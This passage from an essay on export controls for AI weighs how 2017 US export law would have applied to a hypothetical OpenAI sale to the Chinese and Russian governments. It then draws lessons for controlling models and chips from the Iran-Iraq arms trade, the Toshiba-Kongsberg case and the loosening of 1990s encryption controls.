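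A promise was harder to prosecute than a delivery because exporters often sign contracts that depend on getting a license. OpenAI could have legally promised Moscow access "subject to US law." But the EAR forbade conspiring to violate them, as well as selling or financing an item knowing that a violation was coming. A secret agreement to ship a controlled system without a license would therefore have been illegal before anything left the country. Prosecutors would have struggled to show which license the deal required if nobody had yet built or classified the system.

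The arms rules went further and required approval even to propose a weapons sale to China. Russia joined China on the list of embargoed countries only in 2021, so making the same proposal to Russia without approval in 2017 would not have broken this rule.

Funders also tend to want progress reports. If OpenAI had sent Russian engineers unpublished technology, or shown it to them in San Francisco, each transfer could have been an export years before the AI was finished. But most of what a laboratory knew about machine learning in 2017 was probably not on the control list, and research it meant to publish was exempt.

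Export law applied only to delivery, except for proposals to sell weapons to China, plans to break the rules, and technical information shared along the way. None of these exceptions clearly fits the discussions that Hedley and others described. No rule required OpenAI to tell the government about those discussions.

A buyer would still have taken a large risk, because the law in force on the day of delivery is the one that applies. BIS has occasionally protected old contracts. When it extended the military end-use rule to Venezuela, it exempted deals signed before November 7, 2014. But the 2020 expansion exempted only shipments already on their way when the rule took effect on June 29, and those had to be exported before July 27. A Chinese ministry that paid in 2017 for a system due ten years later would have been betting that Washington would not change the rules before delivery.

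### If the buyers got only accounts

Suppose OpenAI had kept its future AI on servers in California and sold accounts to the Chinese and Russian governments. BIS said in three opinions on cloud services, issued between 2009 and 2014, that this kind of service was not an export of software, and in 2017 it had not yet changed its position. So export law might not have covered even the delivery of the service, except perhaps for answers that contained controlled technology.

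The limits on what Americans could do for foreigners were also narrower. They covered help with missiles and with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended them to support for foreign military intelligence only after Congress required it in the 2018 act, as the bureau recounts in its 2021 rule. In 2017, an American company could have helped a Chinese military-intelligence bureau sort its files without a BIS license, as long as the company provided no controlled technology and the work involved no weapons. Treasury sanctions would have forbidden the same service for the GRU.

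The 2017 rules therefore covered remote access less than any other form of sale. Remote access was also the form that the US government could most easily have ended later, as its treatment of Anthropic showed in 2026.

All this assumes that the seller's government objects to the sale. The Iran-Iraq War shows what happens when many governments don't.

### Arming both sides of the Iran-Iraq War

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, and the war lasted until 1988. By early 1984 the number of countries supplying arms or other support had risen from 3 to 18 for Iraq and from 5 to 17 for Iran, according to *The Iraq-Iran War and the Arms Trade* (1984), a fact sheet from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Iran had some 40 suppliers between 1980 and 1986, according to SIPRI's 1987 yearbook. The British defence ministry broadly agreed with that figure, according to Hansard (1995), the record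 of the British parliament.

SIPRI's fact sheet gives no total for the countries on both lists. CIA's *Iran-Iraq* (1984), a declassified intelligence assessment, describes sales to both sides from China, Italy, Poland, Romania and South Korea. Combining the two sources adds Spain and France, although France's deliveries to Iran seem to have been the last three boats of a 1974 order. That makes at least seven countries by early 1984, and the true number was probably higher. The Soviet Union and the United States also supported both sides, mostly through allies.

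China was the clearest case of a state selling to both sides. By the end of 1983 it had agreed to sell about $3.8 billion in arms to Iraq, including tanks and fighter aircraft, and more than $500 million in arms to Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Allies Took Part in ’87 Arms Sales to Iran* (1988), citing intelligence sources, reported that China was Iran's largest supplier in 1987, with $600 million in exports, while repeatedly denying that it sold Iran anything.

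Money was the most common motive. According to the CIA, Chinese and West European sales to Iran grew largely because the sellers wanted hard currency and oil. Demand for weapons was weak elsewhere, according to *Profiteering on the Iran-Iraq war*, so two belligerents with oil to sell were attractive customers. MERIP's *Arms Merchants in the Gulf War* (1984) adds that suppliers were trying to put themselves in a good position to win later contracts. Some suppliers had political reasons. East European states sold to Iran partly because Moscow wanted to keep a connection with Tehran, Egypt hoped to mend its relations with other Arab states, and France feared an Iraqi defeat. In *Fanning the Flames* (1988), an investigative account of the trade, Timmerman thought few countries had any scruples about supplying either side or both.

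According to SIPRI, one private dealer bought captured Iranian tanks and guns from Iraq and sold them back to Iran. But the CIA estimated that the gray market in which such dealers worked equaled no more than a few percent of sales between governments. Export controls did not block most of the trade, because the authorities that would have had to refuse permission were making or approving the sales.

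Embargoes by single suppliers worked poorly when substitutes were available. The Soviet Union stopped shipments to Iraq at the start of the war. East European countries took more than $1 billion in Iraqi orders over the next six months, and Moscow then resumed deliveries, apparently because the embargo was gaining it no influence. The American embargo on Iran worked better. Iran had a large stock of American equipment and struggled to find spare parts for it. Iranian buyers also lost at least several hundred million dollars to arms brokers who failed to deliver.

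Something similar is probably true of AI. Refusing to sell an ordinary model changes little if rivals can get a comparable one elsewhere, and published weights make that even easier than buying tanks was. The most advanced chips are more like American aircraft parts, because very few companies can make a substitute. But Iran and Iraq used up ammunition every day, so each arms supplier could reconsider the following month. A buyer that has a model's weights needs no further delivery until it wants a better model, so the supplier and its government have fewer chances to change their minds.

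### How Toshiba's machines got past CoCom

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, began coordinating Western controls on sales to communist countries in January 1950. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes it as a gentlemen's agreement. No treaty bound its members. They kept the control lists secret, and each government handled its own licensing and enforcement. An exception to the embargo generally needed every member's consent. In the 1980s the committee had about a dozen permanent staff and an annual budget of roughly $500,000.

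In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, arranged to supply the Soviet Union with four milling machines. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, provided the computers to control them. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case*, the four machines cost $17.4 million in total, and each weighed over 220 tonnes and could cut along nine axes at once to shape ship propellers up to 30 feet across. A more precisely shaped propeller is quieter, which makes a submarine harder to detect.

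CoCom's rules barred the sale, so Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler two-axis model to a civilian facility in Leningrad. That model didn't appear in the company's sales brochures, but no inspector questioned the application. Tokyo District Court's *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988) found that officials assumed applications were true except in special cases, and that the company had exploited this trust. Inspecting the cargo might not have helped much, because Toshiba Machine shipped the equipment with a two-axis control and planned to convert it in the Soviet Union.

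The fraud took years to come out. Japanese officials said that the Moscow manager of the small trading firm behind the deal had written to CoCom after nobody would pay him to keep quiet. Pentagon officials said they had worked it out from a series of clues. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), by a CIA officer, records that US officials took their intelligence to the Japanese government in 1986 and were met with a denial. In December of that year the Japanese government rejected a second complaint, relying again on information from Toshiba, which had misled it the first time. It admitted the violation only in mid-1987.

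By then the time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had run out. Prosecutors could bring charges only over a follow-up delivery of twelve cutter heads and some computer programs in 1984. The court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about 0.05% of the price of the four machines, and gave two managers suspended prison sentences.

The consequences outside the courtroom were heavier:

- Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, and the chairman and president of the parent company resigned.
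- Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and proposed extending the time limit for prosecuting such cases from two years to ten.
- Japan raised the maximum prison term from three years to five and planned to more than double its inspectors from 34 to 80. Its law had treated exporting as a right, as National Academies explain, and the 1987 amendments changed when the ministry could restrict it.
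- The United States declined to renew an export license held by another Toshiba company (CIA, 1987), and Congress passed sanctions in August 1988.

American companies including IBM and Hewlett-Packard had lobbied against a ban on Toshiba's products because many of them depended on its parts. President Reagan had also opposed mandatory sanctions, arguing that the real problem was weak national control systems (Reagan Library, 1987).

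It is less clear how much harm the sale did. One Pentagon official thought the sale had saved Soviet propeller designers seven to ten years of work, and put the American cost of countering the quieter submarines at $25 to $30 billion. The Tokyo court saw no proof that the deal had interfered with international peace and security. Neither statement settles the matter, because many people in the Defense Department were using the case to argue for more money for submarines, according to the CIA officer, and the court was explaining why it had been lenient.

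A check on AI exports could fail in much the same way. An official who receives an application for a "general office model" has to rely largely on the vendor's description, and a model's weights are harder to judge than a machine with a known number of axes. The buyer can also retrain the model after delivery, much as Toshiba Machine planned to convert its equipment. Testing the model before export would help, but testers can miss abilities that the buyer brings out later.

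Detection would be harder than it was in the 1980s. Toshiba Machine had to send new parts and software after the Soviet engineers complained about their machines, and prosecutors could bring charges only over those later shipments. A buyer of model weights may never need to contact the vendor again. Large computing clusters are easier to find because they need buildings, electricity and a steady supply of equipment. But BIS's November 2026 rule on rented chips relies heavily on what data centers tell exporters about their customers, so a false declaration could defeat it too.

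### How encryption controls gave way

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of strong encryption because it wanted to keep reading foreign communications. American businesses wanted to protect their own data and sell secure products abroad. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Research Council, 1996) describes how these aims conflicted with the government's.

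The controls depended largely on key length. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so a 56-bit key has

2⁵⁶ ÷ 2⁴⁰ = 65,536

times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. For years, companies could export mass-market products easily only if they used weak keys of about 40 bits. In January 1997 a student at Berkeley broke a message with a 40-bit key in under four hours. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. American companies were having to offer foreign customers products that a small organization could defeat.

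The stronger programs were also small enough to spread over the internet. PGP, a free American program for encrypting email, reached other countries soon after its release in 1991. In 1997 its supporters exported the source code of a newer version as printed books, which the rules didn't restrict, and scanned the pages in Europe.

Foreign competition added commercial pressure to loosen the rules. Buyers could get comparable products from countries with weaker controls, as WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon* explains. American officials were ready to relax their rules again if the European Union did. Koops's *Crypto Law Survey* reports that the Wassenaar states left public-domain encryption uncontrolled in 1998 and lifted a 64-bit limit on mass-market products in December 2000.

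The legal pressure came from Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. He argued that requiring a license to publish it violated his freedom of speech. A federal appeals court agreed in May 1999. It withdrew that decision in September to rehear the case, so the ruling never became a lasting precedent, but the government had good reason to fear losing.

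The Clinton administration had already been easing its encryption controls in stages. It first relaxed the rules for banks and for products that included a way to recover the key, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, and in 1998 it relaxed them for 56-bit products. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to most users after a technical review, and in January 2000, after further criticism from companies and privacy groups, it issued broader rules. Industry saw these as a victory, according to Diffie and Landau's *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000). Commercial pressure was probably the most important reason for the change, because it grew every year and came from companies the government wanted to succeed. It was hard to resist because encryption was easy to copy, so the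 controls were costing American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from foreigners.

The government kept some of its controls. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), from the agency now called BIS, says that officials kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organizations and "nations of concern". So the remaining controls covered the kind of customer OpenAI's executives reportedly had in mind in 2017. A government can stop trying to keep software from the whole world and still forbid its companies to sell directly to a rival's army, though that army can use whatever is freely available.

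For published AI models, most of this history applies directly. Their weights are as easy to copy as PGP was, foreign developers offer good alternatives, and American companies complain about lost sales. The free-speech argument is less certain to work. Other programmers could read the code Bernstein wrote, but nobody can read a model's weights that way, so a court might treat them as a machine rather than as speech. No court has settled this question for export controls on weights.

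Closed models are easier to control than encryption was. A competent programmer could write a strong encryption program from a published description, but few organizations can afford to train a leading model.

Encryption also ran on any personal computer, so governments had no scarce hardware to control. But an army would need at least 35,000 H100 chips to run a thousand copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 at once. Chip controls can't stop an army from using a downloaded model for a few important tasks, but they can make it much harder to use one throughout a large military.
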